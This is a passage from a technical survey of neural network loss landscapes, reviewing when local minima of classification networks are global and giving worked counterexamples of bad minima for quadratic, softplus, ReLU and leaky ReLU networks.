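Proposition 1 applies to XOR with three quadratic neurons and this extension applies with two, but one is enough. N has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose eigenvalues are, respectively, twice the total slope of the positive class and minus twice the total slope of the negative class. These totals are equal because the derivative with respect to a₀ is zero. If they are not zero, N is invertible, so Nw = 0 implies w = 0. Moving w along (1, 1) if a > 0, or along (1, −1) if a < 0, then lowers the loss. Case 1 covers a = 0. So every local minimum has zero training error.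 The classifier (x₁ + x₂)² − 2, for example, has zero training error.

Without conditions on the data, quadratic networks of any width can have bad local minima. Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann (2020) construct such minima in *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks*, for squared loss, trainable output weights and no offset. The simplest case has one example, x = 1 with target 1, and the network aw². At a = −1 and w = 0 the output is zero, and no small change can make it positive, so none reduces the error. However, a = w = 1 fits the example exactly. Adding neurons does not remove the bad minimum, since they can all have w = 0 and negative output weights.

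In their analysis, gradient descent from a random start can stop at a non-global point only if the matrix corresponding to N, with errors in place of slopes, does not have both positive and negative eigenvalues. The data in Proposition 1 rule this out. Unless the slopes are zero, positive-only directions give uᵀNu > 0 and negative-only directions give uᵀNu < 0, so a neuron has a direction that lowers the loss whether its output weight is positive or negative.

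Kazemipour and colleagues change the network instead, by adding a trainable multiple of |x|² to its output. At a critical point, the derivative with respect to the new weight is zero, which makes the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues zero. Eigenvalues that all have the same sign and sum to zero must all be zero, and the point is then a global minimum. With this addition, a width equal to the input dimension d is enough. An earlier result they review needed 2d neurons, with at least d output weights fixed at positive values and at least d at negative ones. That requirement resembles the factor of two in Theorem 1, which also comes from the signs of the output weights.

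*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) explains that once the width reaches the input dimension, quadratic neurons can represent every quadratic form, so additional neurons do not enlarge the set of functions. If the loss is convex in the network's function, a bad local minimum can occur only where small weight changes cannot move that function in every possible direction. The network is not at such a point if the weight vectors of the neurons with non-zero output weights span the input space. This corresponds to the part of the M = r argument where those weight vectors form a basis and Lemma 1 alone is enough. Arjevani and colleagues also find that bad minima can exist in very wide polynomial networks, so the additional condition on the data in Proposition 1 is not redundant.

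### Subspaces at any angle

A change of coordinates extends the theorem to class subspaces at any angle, as the section on checking the data explains. One can also check the proof directly, replacing the positive-only basis vectors with all vectors in the joint span that are perpendicular to the negative class. Liang and colleagues do not carry out this check, but each step goes through:

- **Number of directions.** The vectors in the joint span that are perpendicular to the negative class form a subspace with r − r− dimensions, the same number as before. P therefore has as many rows as before.
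- **Non-zero components.** A non-zero vector u in this subspace cannot also be perpendicular to the whole positive class, since it would then be perpendicular to the joint span that contains it. The part of the positive class subspace perpendicular to u therefore has r+ − 1 dimensions. For a fixed u, the full-rank condition implies that with probability one no positive example lies there.
- **Leftover examples.** The directions uⱼ in case 2 depend on the examples, so the previous point does not cover them. But the full-rank condition applies to every set of r+ positive examples at once, so fewer than r+ of them can be perpendicular to any non-zero uⱼ.

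The rest of the proof uses only the signs of the terms and the number of equations. Theorem 1 therefore holds with the same width at any angle between the subspaces, and so does Proposition 1, whose proof needs only one suitable direction for each class. For example, if the positive examples lie on the line through (1, 0) and the negative examples on the line through (1, 1), the direction for the positive class is (1, −1) and the direction for the negative class is (0, 1). With four examples, the bound is eight softplus neurons, as for XOR.

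The angle still affects how quickly the loss can fall. If the two class lines meet at an angle φ, a unit vector perpendicular to the negative line has a component sin φ along a unit positive example, and the neuron part of Q contains the square of that component. At 1 degree, sin²φ is about 0.0003, so the terms that make Q negative are more than 3,000 times smaller than at a right angle. The theorem still rules out a bad local minimum, but the loss near a critical point may be almost flat in the direction the proof uses.

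When the subspaces are perpendicular and the neurons are ReLUs, a proof can use only first derivatives. In *Global Convergence and Geometric Characterization of Slow to Fast Weight Evolution*, Long, Yin and Xin (2020) study two perpendicular d-dimensional class subspaces, with d > 1, and describe XOR detection as the one-dimensional version. They use the ordinary hinge loss, averaged over the whole data distribution, and fix half of the output weights at 1 and half at −1. Every critical point then has zero loss unless the network outputs zero throughout one of the class subspaces.

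The proof by Long and colleagues splits the gradient for each neuron into two perpendicular parts, one from each class, and both must be zero. A ReLU is active only for inputs on one side of a hyperplane, so the contributions from a single class all point into the same half-space and cannot cancel. A softplus neuron is active for every input, so the contributions of x and −x can cancel, as they do for XOR at zero weights. The proof of Theorem 1 therefore has to use the curvature of the neurons. But the theorem covers every local minimum, while the result of Long and colleagues excludes points where the ReLUs output zero on a whole class.

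## ReLU and leaky ReLU networks

The separable theorem requires neurons with σ′ > 0 everywhere, and the subspace theorem requires σ″ > 0. The ReLU meets neither condition, since its slope is zero for negative z and it has no curvature on either side of its kink. The leaky ReLU equals z for z ≥ 0 and αz for z < 0, where α is a constant between 0 and 1, often small. It has a positive slope on both sides but no curvature.

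The subspace proof fails for these networks because their activations are piecewise linear. The σ″ term in the second derivative Q disappears, and the remaining term is never negative if the loss is convex, so the test Q ≥ 0 holds at bad points as well as good ones. The sign argument for separable classes needs only a positive slope, so it may still work for leaky ReLUs.

### Flat and sharp minima

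Laurent and von Brecht (2018), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, analyze networks of any depth with ReLUs or leaky ReLUs and the ordinary hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). The activations and the loss are both piecewise linear, so weight space divides into cells within which no neuron's input changes sign on any training example and no example crosses the margin.

The smallest case has one ReLU and one example, x = 1 with label +1. The output is a·max(0, w), and there are three kinds of region:

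| Region | Loss |
|---|---|
| w < 0 | 1 |
| w > 0 and aw < 1 | 1 − aw |
| w > 0 and aw > 1 | 0 |

In the second region the loss is linear in a for fixed w, and linear in w for fixed a. Laurent and von Brecht's Theorem 1 generalizes this by showing that on each cell the loss is a constant plus terms that are linear in each layer's parameters separately. Its second derivative with respect to any single weight is therefore zero, so the eigenvalues of the Hessian add up to zero. In the example they are 1 and −1. A function whose Hessian eigenvalues add up to zero everywhere is called harmonic, and it has no local minimum inside a cell unless it is constant there.

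This leaves two types of local minimum. A flat minimum lies inside or on the edge of a cell where the loss is constant. A sharp minimum lies on a boundary between cells, and the loss is not constant in any of them. The Hessian is zero inside a cell of constant loss and does not exist at a sharp minimum, so second-order tests like those used for smooth neurons give no information at either.

Theorem 2 of the same paper states that every sharp minimum has positive loss. Suppose the loss is zero at some point. Multiplying the output layer by slightly more than 1 and slightly changing the offsets moves every example strictly past the margin and every neuron off its kink, while the loss stays at zero. The point therefore borders a flat cell, so it is not sharp.

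The converse, that every flat minimum has zero loss, is false for ReLUs, because the region w < 0 above is flat and has loss 1. With a leaky ReLU, the loss there is 1 − αaw, which is not constant. By Theorem 3, the converse holds for fully connected leaky ReLU networks if the data are generic. With two classes, data are not generic if a weighted sum of some positive inputs equals a weighted sum of some negative inputs and the two sets of weights have the same total. Each weight is the example's weight in the loss times one of 1, α, …, α^L, where L is the number of hidden layers. There are finitely many such equations, so inputs drawn independently from continuous distributions satisfy none of them with probability one.

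The XOR points satisfy the linear relation (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (1, −1) + (−1, 1). Suppose every neuron in a one-hidden-layer leaky ReLU network has positive input on all four points, and every output is between −1 and 1. The output on these points is then a linear function plus an offset, its contributions to the four losses cancel, and the total hinge loss is exactly 4. The loss is therefore constant over the region of parameter space where these conditions hold. No linear function plus an offset classifies XOR correctly, so every point in this region is a local minimum with nonzero training error.

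Moving one of the points slightly makes the data generic, but the network still has a bad local minimum at the best linear fit, and that minimum is now sharp. Theorem 3 describes where local minima with positive loss can lie but does not rule them out.

### Critical points where the loss has a kink

The loss has no gradient at a sharp minimum, so Laurent and von Brecht use the Clarke subdifferential. At a given point, this set consists of the limits of gradients along sequences approaching that point where the loss is differentiable, together with all weighted averages of those limits. A point is critical in the Clarke sense if its Clarke subdifferential contains zero.

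For example, let f(x) = wx, with a positive example at x = 1 and a negative one at x = 2. The total hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + 2w).

The loss has slope −1 for w < −½, 1 for w between −½ and 1, and 2 for w > 1. At w = −½ the subdifferential is the interval from −1 to 1, which contains zero. At w = 1 it is the interval from 1 to 2, which does not. The only critical point is therefore w = −½, where the loss is 1.5.

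Similar averages arise in training. Gradient descent with small steps keeps jumping across w = −½, with about half its steps on each side, so the slopes it follows average to zero. Laurent and von Brecht explain that the weights in the average generally correspond to the share of time the path spends in each cell.

Every local minimum is critical in this sense, but a critical point need not be a local minimum. For example, the function −|w| has a Clarke critical point at its maximum, w = 0.

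### Leaky ReLUs on separable data

Laurent and von Brecht's Theorem 4 covers networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, trained with the ordinary hinge loss on linearly separable classes. At every Clarke critical point, either the loss is zero or all the output weights are zero.

The proof adapts the sign argument for smooth neurons. If some output weight aⱼ is not zero, the critical-point condition for that neuron's input weights is

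Σᵢ ρᵢ yᵢ xᵢ = 0,

where the inputs include a constant coordinate. Each ρᵢ is an average, over the neighboring cells, of the slope of the loss times the slope of the neuron, so it is never negative. Taking the inner product with a separating vector u shows that every ρᵢ is zero. At least one neighboring cell has positive weight in the average, and the neuron's slope there is at least α. The slope of the hinge loss must therefore be zero on every example in that cell, so the loss is zero in the cell and, by continuity, at the critical point.

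A three-point example shows that the exception for zero output weights is necessary. The positive examples are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the negative example is at (0, 1). The network has one leaky ReLU with input weights (1, 0), an inner offset of 2, output weight 0 and a₀ = 1. It outputs 1 on all three points, so it misclassifies the negative example, and the total loss is 2.

This point is a local minimum. The neuron's inputs on the positive examples are 1 and 3, and its input on the negative example is 2, halfway between them. If the neuron's weight vector isn't tilted, lowering the output on the negative example by δ lowers the two positive outputs by 2δ in total. This raises the loss on the positive examples by at least 2δ and reduces the loss on the negative example by only δ. Tilting the weight vector toward the second coordinate would separate the classes, but the effect of a tilt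 is multiplied by the output weight. Any small non-zero output weight already raises the loss by more than a small tilt can reduce it.

Adding a second copy of the negative example removes this minimum. Lowering a₀ from 1 then raises the loss on the positive examples by as much as it lowers the loss on the negative ones, so the total stays the same and the tilt can then reduce it. At a₀ = 0.6, with output weight 0.1 and input weights (1, −0.5), the total loss is 3.9, compared with 4 at the original point. More generally, Theorem 5 proves that every local minimum is global if the two classes have equal total weight in the loss. Unbalanced data can meet this condition if examples of the smaller class are given more weight.

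A smooth hinge loss does not need equal class weights. Two cases show that every local minimum then has zero training error:

- **Some aⱼ is not zero.** Move wⱼ along u if aⱼ is positive, and along −u if it is negative. The neuron is strictly increasing, so yᵢ f(xᵢ) grows at a positive rate on every example. The loss falls unless every slope sᵢ is zero.
- **Some aⱼ is zero.** The short proof of Lemma 1 applies after a small change to wⱼ that takes the neuron off its kink on every example. Such a change leaves the loss the same, and the result is again that every slope is zero.

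As in the smooth case, the argument works for any second network g. In the three-point example, the fourth-power hinge has slope 0 at both positive examples and slope 32 at the negative one, so any small enough decrease in a₀ lowers the loss.

This is consistent with the summary table in Liang and colleagues, which has a "No" for leaky ReLUs under the separable theorem. A "No" means that the theorem doesn't hold for all neurons in the class. Their leaky ReLU class contains every piecewise continuous function with σ(z) = z for z ≥ 0, including the plain ReLU, so a counterexample for the plain ReLU is enough for a "No". The "No" under the subspace theorem is stronger, because their counterexample there works for every neuron in the class.

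### Dead data points

For ReLUs, the factor σ′ in the sign argument can be zero, so an example can have positive loss without contributing to the gradient. Laurent and von Brecht's Theorem 6 shows that this is the only obstacle on separable data. If an example has positive hinge loss at a Clarke critical point of a network with one hidden layer, then every ReLU with a non-zero output weight has an input of zero or less on that example. The network's output on such a dead data point is just a₀.

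Here is such a minimum on four points on a line, with a negative example at x = 0 and positive examples at 1, 3 and 4. The network is

f(x) = 3·max(0, x − 2).

| x | Label | Input to the ReLU | Output | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The neuron outputs zero at the first two points and still does after small changes to its weights, while the other two points stay well past the margin. Changing the output offset a₀ raises one of the first two points' losses by as much as it lowers the other. The total loss is therefore 2 for all nearby weights, although the network misclassifies the point at x = 0 and the function 4·max(0, x) − 2 has zero loss on the same data. The fourth-power hinge does not remove the minimum, because (1 + a₀)⁴ + (1 − a₀)⁴ is smallest at a₀ = 0.

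With a leaky ReLU and α = 0.1, the same weights give outputs of −0.6 and −0.3 on the first two points. Increasing the input weight now raises the output at x = 1 and does not change the output at x = 0. The total loss therefore falls at a rate of 0.3, so these weights are no longer a critical point.

Theorem 6 also gives a test to run after training. If the data are separable and every example activates at least one ReLU with a non-zero output weight, the weights either have zero hinge loss or are not at a critical point.

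Adding neurons does not prevent dead data points, because a network can have all its neurons switched off at once. Liang and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer in Proposition 2. Their inputs include a constant coordinate, and K is the largest norm of any input. Each neuron gets a weight of −K − 1 on the constant coordinate and a weight vector of length 1 on the others, so its input is at most −1 on every example. The network then outputs the constant a₀, which is chosen to minimize the loss. Small changes to the parameters keep all the neurons off, so this is a local minimum.

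A constant output puts all examples in one class, so the training error is at least the fraction of examples in the smaller class. With balanced classes, the error is one half. The same construction works for any number of neurons, even on data that meet every condition of the separable theorem or the subspace theorem.

Proposition 6 extends the result to feedforward networks of any depth and to any dataset. The construction switches off only the last hidden layer by giving its neurons large negative offsets. The earlier layers can have any weights, since nothing they compute reaches the output. A later section covers how often dead data points occur during training in practice.

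### Stuck at the best linear fit

Leaky ReLUs have no off state, but a network of them can still have a local minimum with nonzero training error when no hyperplane separates the classes. If each neuron stays on one side of its kink for all the training examples, the network computes a linear function of the data plus an offset, and small weight changes keep it linear. Weights that give the best linear fit in this region are therefore a local minimum, even if the network could fit the data better with weights that make it nonlinear.

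A network of purely linear neurons does not have this problem, because it can do no better than the best linear fit. Laurent and von Brecht prove that, for any data, every local minimum of a deep linear network is global under the hinge loss if the classes have equal weight. Adding a kink to the neurons creates better weight settings elsewhere but does not remove the old minimum.

Proposition 3 of Liang and colleagues applies this idea to a smooth hinge loss and one hidden layer of M neurons with σ(z) = z for z ≥ 0. The inputs again include a constant coordinate. The construction has three steps:

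1. Find the vector w* that minimizes the loss of the linear classifier w·x, and let K be the largest value of |w*·xᵢ|.
2. Give every neuron the input weights w*, with K + 1 added to the weight on the constant coordinate. Its input is then at least 1 on every example.
3. Set every output weight to 1/M and a₀ to −(K + 1), so that the network's output is w*·x. (The paper sets a₀ to 0, which leaves the outputs too high by K + 1.)

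The data in the counterexample meet the conditions of the subspace theorem, and the probability that a hyperplane separates them falls exponentially with n. If no hyperplane separates them, the training error at this minimum is above zero. The proof's final claim, that the error is at least the smaller class's share of the examples, does not follow from the construction, because a linear fit may misclassify only a few examples.

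On XOR with a constant coordinate added to the inputs, the best linear fit is the zero function. A leaky ReLU network of any width can therefore have a local minimum where every output is zero and both negative examples are misclassified. Two leaky ReLUs are enough to classify the points correctly, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = (1 − α)|z|. For a network with at least eight softplus neurons, the subspace theorem rules out all bad local minima on the same data.

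This construction and the one that switches off every neuron both rely on the constant coordinate. Without that coordinate, a neuron's inputs on x and −x have opposite signs, so the neuron cannot be on the same side of its kink for both.

#### Squared loss and other losses

The best-known result of this kind concerns regression with the squared loss. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves that a network with one hidden layer of at least two neurons has infinitely many local minima that are not global, all with the same loss as linear least squares. The proof assumes that the inputs are distinct and that no linear function plus an offset fits the targets exactly. The activation may be a ReLU, a leaky ReLU or any other function made of two lines with different slopes that meet at zero, provided the slope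 on the positive side is positive and the other is not negative. The result holds even if the two slopes are 1 and 1.001.

These minima need not misclassify anything. As Yun and colleagues point out, a local minimum can be worse than the global one without having classification errors, and the reverse is also possible. Take x = −2, −1, 1 and 2, with negative labels for the first two points and positive labels for the others. The least-squares fit is 0.6x, and their construction represents it as

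f(x) = max(0, 0.6x + 2.4) − 2.4,

with a second neuron whose output weight is zero. The sum of squared errors is 0.4, and all four signs are correct. The function max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) − 1 fits the labels exactly, so the first point is a local minimum with too high a loss and zero training error.

Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, extend the result to networks of any depth and to any continuous neuron that is linear on some interval but not a polynomial. They also review earlier extensions to deep networks with piecewise linear neurons and arbitrary losses. Their own theorems require a differentiable loss whose derivative is non-zero whenever the outputs differ from the targets. The squared loss meets this condition, but a smooth hinge loss does not because it is flat beyond the margin.

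Their first theorem assumes that every hidden layer has at least two neurons, each with a linear piece that is not constant, and that the target is not a linear function plus an offset. If a best linear fit exists, a set of non-global local minima achieves it. In a network with m weights and d inputs, this set has at least m − d − 1 dimensions. The second theorem requires only one layer of neurons with a constant piece, such as ReLUs, and a target that is not constant. There is then a set of non-global local minima, with at least m − 1 dimensions, where the network outputs the best constant. For two inputs and two hidden neurons, m is 9, so the sets have at least 6 and 8 dimensions, respectively.

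The logistic loss also meets the condition, since its slope is never zero. When the data include both classes, the loss has a minimum over constant outputs, so a ReLU network with this loss has bad local minima whenever it can classify the data correctly. The logistic loss has no local minima, however, for the smooth neurons of the subspace theorem.

It is easy to find these local minima and harder to prove that they are never global. Christof and Kowalczyk derive this from the universal approximation theorem, which states that sums of enough neurons can approximate any continuous function. With one hidden layer, a short version of the argument is possible. Let one neuron carry the linear fit, and let another have output weight zero. Giving the idle neuron new input weights w and a small output weight t changes the loss, to first order, by

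t Σᵢ gᵢ σ(w·xᵢ),

where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example i. If the linear fit were globally optimal, this sum would be zero for every w, because t can have either sign. Since sums of neurons can approximate any function on the data, every gᵢ would then be zero. The condition on the loss excludes that unless the linear fit is exact.

The argument also shows how to leave such a minimum. The idle neuron's input weights can move any distance without changing the loss while its output weight is zero. Once they reach a w for which the sum is not zero, a small output weight lowers the loss. But the gradient is zero at the start of this path, so gradient descent does not follow it.

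The table compares the constructions. "Linear" allows an offset.

| Result | Loss | Data | Neurons | Output at the minimum | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Propositions 2 and 6 | Smooth hinge | Both classes present | ReLU, any width | Best constant | At least the smaller class's share |
| Liang and colleagues, Proposition 3 | Smooth hinge | Different subspaces, not separable | ReLU or leaky ReLU, any width | Best linear fit | Above zero |
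| Yun and colleagues | Squared | Distinct inputs, no exact linear fit | ReLU or leaky ReLU, at least two | Least-squares fit | Can be zero |
| Christof and Kowalczyk, linear piece | Non-zero derivative away from the target | Target not linear, best linear fit exists | At least two per layer | Best linear fit | Can be zero |
| Christof and Kowalczyk, constant piece | Non-zero derivative away from the target | Target not constant, best constant exists | One layer with a constant piece | Best constant | Above zero for two classes |

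### Linear shortcuts

Residual networks such as ResNet have shortcuts that pass the input on unchanged, not through a layer of neurons. Liang and colleagues' Proposition 7 shows that this kind of connection is not enough for the subspace theorem. The network is

f(x) = a·(x + H(x)) + b,

where H is a ReLU network with as many outputs as inputs. If every neuron in the last layer of H is off, H(x) is zero on all the examples, and f is the linear function a·x + b. Setting a and b to the best linear fit gives a local minimum. On data like XOR, where the classes lie on two crossing lines, its training error is above zero.

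The identity connection fails here because it adds only a linear function, and the subspace proof requires curvature. On separable data, a linear term with its own weights would be enough. The derivative of the loss with respect to those weights is, up to a constant, the sum of sᵢyᵢxᵢ. This derivative is zero at a local minimum, so taking its inner product with u again shows that every slope is zero.

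Drabik and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a linear term can also help ReLUs on data that no single threshold separates. Their linear term, a₀x + b₀, is exempt from the size penalty. The inputs are points on a line, with the first two runs of equal labels left of zero and the last two right of it. If the penalty is weak enough, every Clarke stationary point of the penalized logistic loss that classifies all examples correctly is a global minimum.

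The free term makes it possible to reverse the direction of a ReLU without changing the classifier. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, the reversal changes the network's output by a linear function, which the free term can absorb. The proof can therefore use whichever orientation of each neuron gives a direction of descent.

The free term also limits how complicated the classifier can be at a stationary point of the related problem of minimizing weight size. If the penalty includes the neurons' inner offsets, an earlier bound allowed up to 32r + 67 linear pieces for r label switches. With the free term, there are exactly r. For three switches, the classifier has 3 pieces, while the earlier bound allowed up to 163.

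The theorem assumes correct classification because there are bad local minima without it. One example has the points −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels +1, −1, +1 and −1, and a penalty that leaves out the inner offsets. Every ReLU has zero input and output weights and an inner offset of −1, so all the ReLUs are off and stay off under small changes. The free term is the best linear fit for the logistic loss, about −0.42x, which misclassifies the points at −1 and 1. The penalty on the ReLUs is already zero, so no small change reduces the sum of the loss and the penalty.

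### More than two classes

Theorem 6 fails with three or more classes, even for separable data. Laurent and von Brecht draw a four-class example in which a ReLU network has a suboptimal local minimum even though some data points with positive loss activate its neurons.

The obstacle is the same as in Gori and Tesi's argument with several outputs. Separability controls each output's contribution to a neuron's gradient, but the contributions can cancel. Changing the loss does not prevent this, even if one trains a separate yes-or-no output for each class on the same hidden layer.

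Laurent and von Brecht change the training procedure instead. Each class gets its own copy of the hidden layers, and the loss includes a penalty on the squared distance between each copy and the average of all copies. They prove in their Theorem 7 that, for any positive penalty strength, all copies are equal at every critical point. Each class's loss is also critical there by itself, so contributions from different classes can no longer cancel. The two-class results then apply to each class separately, so with ReLUs, an example can have positive loss for a class only if it is dead for that class's output.

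Training requires R copies of the hidden weights, or ten for a network that recognizes digits. Applying the two-class results in this way also makes the data condition stricter, because a hyperplane must separate each class from all the others combined. According to Hajnal's tests, none of the ten digit classes in the MNIST training set meets that condition.

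## What happens when the data conditions fail

Many datasets meet neither the separability condition nor the subspace condition, and on some of them a network of any width has bad local minima. Eight points in the plane are enough to show this:

- Positive: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).
- Negative: (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2).

### A bad local minimum at any width

One example uses a network with M softplus or quadratic neurons and a convex smooth hinge loss, such as max(z + 1, 0)⁷. Every input weight vector wⱼ is zero, each output weight aⱼ can be any positive number, and a₀ is −σ(0)Σⱼaⱼ. The network then outputs zero for all eight examples. Zero counts as positive, so the network misclassifies the four negative examples. The training loss is ℓ(0).

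No small change to the weights lowers this loss:

1. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, so ℓ(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)) ≥ ℓ(0) − ℓ′(0) yᵢ f(xᵢ) for every example.
2. Average this over the n = 8 examples. The offset a₀ cancels because the classes have equal size, which leaves L ≥ ℓ(0) − (ℓ′(0)/n) Σⱼ aⱼ G(wⱼ), where G(w) = Σᵢ yᵢ σ(w·xᵢ).
3. At w = 0, G is zero. Its gradient there is σ′(0) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ = 0, and its Hessian is σ″(0) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. The positive examples contribute 2I to the last sum and the negative examples −8I, where I is the identity matrix, so the Hessian is −6σ″(0)I.
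4. G therefore has a local maximum of zero at w = 0. A small enough change keeps every aⱼ positive and every G(wⱼ) at or below zero, so L ≥ ℓ(0).

Much better weights exist. A network with a single quadratic neuron can compute 5/2 − (x₁ + x₂)², which equals 1.5 on every positive example and −1.5 on every negative one. Two softplus neurons with input weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and equal negative output weights can also classify the points correctly.

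Step 1 requires a convex loss. With the bounded loss 2h/(1 + h), where h is the seventh-power hinge, ℓ″(0) is −3.5, so changing a₀ alone from this point lowers the loss.

The same proof works for any two classes that have the same mean if one is more spread out in every direction. At the minimum, the network outputs the best constant, and the output weights are all positive if the negative class is more spread out, or all negative if the positive class is. Giving the neurons inner offsets does not remove the minimum.

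### The way out through a zero output weight

The proof needs every aⱼ to be strictly positive. If some aⱼ is zero, a small change can make it negative, and the product aⱼG(wⱼ) is then positive for any small non-zero wⱼ. The lower bound in step 2 drops below ℓ(0), and the loss can in fact fall. For example, with one quadratic neuron and all weights zero, moving to a = −0.1, w = (0.1, 0.1) and a₀ = 0.0025 shifts every output by 0.0015 in the right direction and reduces the total loss from 8 to about 7.92.

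While wⱼ is zero, aⱼ can shrink to zero without changing any output, provided a₀ compensates, and the loss can fall from there. The loss therefore never rises along this path out of the bad minimum, and Arjevani and colleagues call such a point escapable. As with the idle ReLU neuron, gradient descent does not follow the path.

For quadratic neurons, training can reach such minima from many starting points. Arjevani and colleagues show that continuous gradient descent keeps aⱼ² − |wⱼ|²/2 constant for each neuron. If training on the eight points starts with every output weight aⱼ greater than |wⱼ|/√2, this constant is positive, so no aⱼ can reach zero and they all stay positive.

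With positive output weights, the network always misclassifies at least one of these points. For any convex neuron, σ(t) + σ(−t) never decreases as |t| grows. The negative examples are twice as far out as the positive ones, so G(w) is at most zero for every w, and therefore Σᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ) = Σⱼ aⱼG(wⱼ) ≤ 0. This sum would be positive if the network classified every example correctly. For squared loss and neurons that compute an even power, Arjevani and colleagues prove more generally that, at any width, bad minima at wⱼ = 0 can attract a set of starting points with positive volume.

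### Dropping one condition at a time

The eight points violate both conditions of the subspace theorem. Each class spans the whole plane, so r+ = r− = r = 2 and Δr = 0. The full-rank condition also fails because the positive examples (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are linearly dependent.

Liang and colleagues give a one-dimensional example that fails only the subspace condition. Each positive example is equally likely to be at 2 or −1, and the negative examples are all at 0.5. Any non-zero number is linearly independent, so the samples have full rank, but both classes span the same line. When the two positive points occur equally often in the sample, both classes have mean 0.5 and the positive class is more spread out. A network of any width then has a bad local minimum where all output weights are negative.

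Liang and colleagues illustrate a failure of the full-rank condition with positive examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and negative examples at (0, 0). They assign the negative class to the line through the origin and (0, 1), which makes Δr = 1, so only the full-rank condition fails. But the smallest subspace that contains the negative examples is the origin itself. With that choice, r− = 0 and r = r+ = 1, so Δr = 0 and the example fails the subspace condition instead.

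Six points in three dimensions separate the two conditions properly:

- Positive: (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).
- Negative: (2, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

Here r+ = r− = 2 and r = 3, so Δr = 1, and the class subspaces meet at right angles. Only the full-rank condition fails, because the first two positive examples are linearly dependent. If it held, the subspace theorem would rule out bad local minima for 12 or more neurons.

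Let the second network g consist of two threshold neurons. One outputs 2 if x₂ ≥ ½, the other outputs −2 if x₃ ≥ ½, and both output zero otherwise. They classify (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) correctly with a margin above 1, so the loss on these two examples is zero and stays zero under small changes to the parameters. The other four points lie on one line, with the negative examples twice as far from the origin as the positive ones. Softplus neurons with wⱼ = 0 and positive output weights therefore give a local minimum on these four points, as before. The network misclassifies (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) at any width, although the polynomial 5/2 − x₁² − 4x₃² has the right sign on all six points.

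### A necessary condition for strictly convex neurons

A second network can also create a bad local minimum when the two classes have different means. In Proposition 11, Liang and colleagues give each example a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0. The multipliers have the same positive total in both classes and satisfy Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ = 0, so the classes have the same weighted mean. If the matrix

N = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

is positive definite or negative definite for some such multipliers, meaning that its eigenvalues are all positive or all negative, then some g produces a local minimum with non-zero training error. A guarantee that covers every g is therefore possible only if N is never definite.

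The multipliers stand for the slopes of the loss at the minimum. To produce them, Liang and colleagues build g from threshold neurons that output a chosen number μᵢ in a tiny box around each input xᵢ. They give the example with the largest multiplier an output of magnitude 1 with the wrong sign. They then choose the other outputs so that each slope is proportional to its multiplier, which is possible because ℓ′ is continuous and falls to zero. Small changes to the boxes do not affect the outputs on the data. The other neurons have wⱼ = 0, and the tangent argument then works as it did for the eight points. The argument again requires a convex loss, although the proposition does not list this condition.

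The numbers μᵢ must stay fixed during training, because changing them would immediately lower the loss. The theorems for separable classes and for classes in different subspaces allow any g, including one with frozen weights, so it is fair to test them with fixed μᵢ. The proposition leaves open whether a guarantee only for networks in which every weight is trainable could cover more datasets.

The condition has a simple geometric consequence. Suppose a negative example x₀ lies strictly inside the convex hull of the positive class, the smallest convex region that contains all its inputs. Then x₀ is a weighted average of positive examples that surround it. If these averaging weights are the multipliers and x₀ has multiplier 1, then

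N = Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)(xᵢ − x₀)ᵀ, summed over the positive examples,

which is positive definite. One example inside the other class's hull is therefore enough to rule out a guarantee for every g, even if all the other examples are easy to separate.

### The exact condition for quadratic neurons

Proposition 12 covers networks with more than d quadratic neurons, σ(z) = z². Every local minimum of such a network has zero training error for every g if and only if N is indefinite for all multipliers that have the same positive total in both classes. Indefinite means that N has at least one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The weighted means no longer have to match, because a quadratic neuron has zero slope at z = 0. XOR meets the condition because its N always has one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

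Sufficiency follows from the previous theorem's proof for quadratic neurons, which shows that, at a local minimum, the matrix N with the slopes as multipliers cannot have eigenvalues of both signs. If every allowed choice of multipliers gives N eigenvalues of both signs, the slopes must therefore all be zero. To prove necessity, Liang and colleagues use the same boxes as in Proposition 11.

Checking every choice of multipliers directly is impossible, but the hyperplane separation theorem turns the condition into one about shapes. N is never positive semidefinite, meaning that it always has a negative eigenvalue, exactly when some positive semidefinite matrix B makes xᵀBx smaller on every positive example than on any negative one. The region where xᵀBx is below a threshold is an ellipsoid centered at the origin, possibly infinitely long in some directions. The exact condition therefore requires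 two such ellipsoids:

- One contains every positive example and no negative example.
- The other contains every negative example and no positive example.

A semidefinite program, which optimizes over positive semidefinite matrices, can search for each ellipsoid. For XOR, the strips |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 1 and |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1 are suitable. For the eight points, a disc of radius 1.5 contains only the positive examples, but any ellipsoid that contains the negative examples also contains the positive ones.

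Classes that meet the subspace theorem's conditions pass this test, because a thin ellipsoid around one class subspace can exclude all examples of the other class. Classes with small noise that makes Δr zero can still pass if the ellipsoids can be thick enough to contain the noise without reaching an example of the other class. In four dimensions, five quadratic neurons are then enough for the guarantee.

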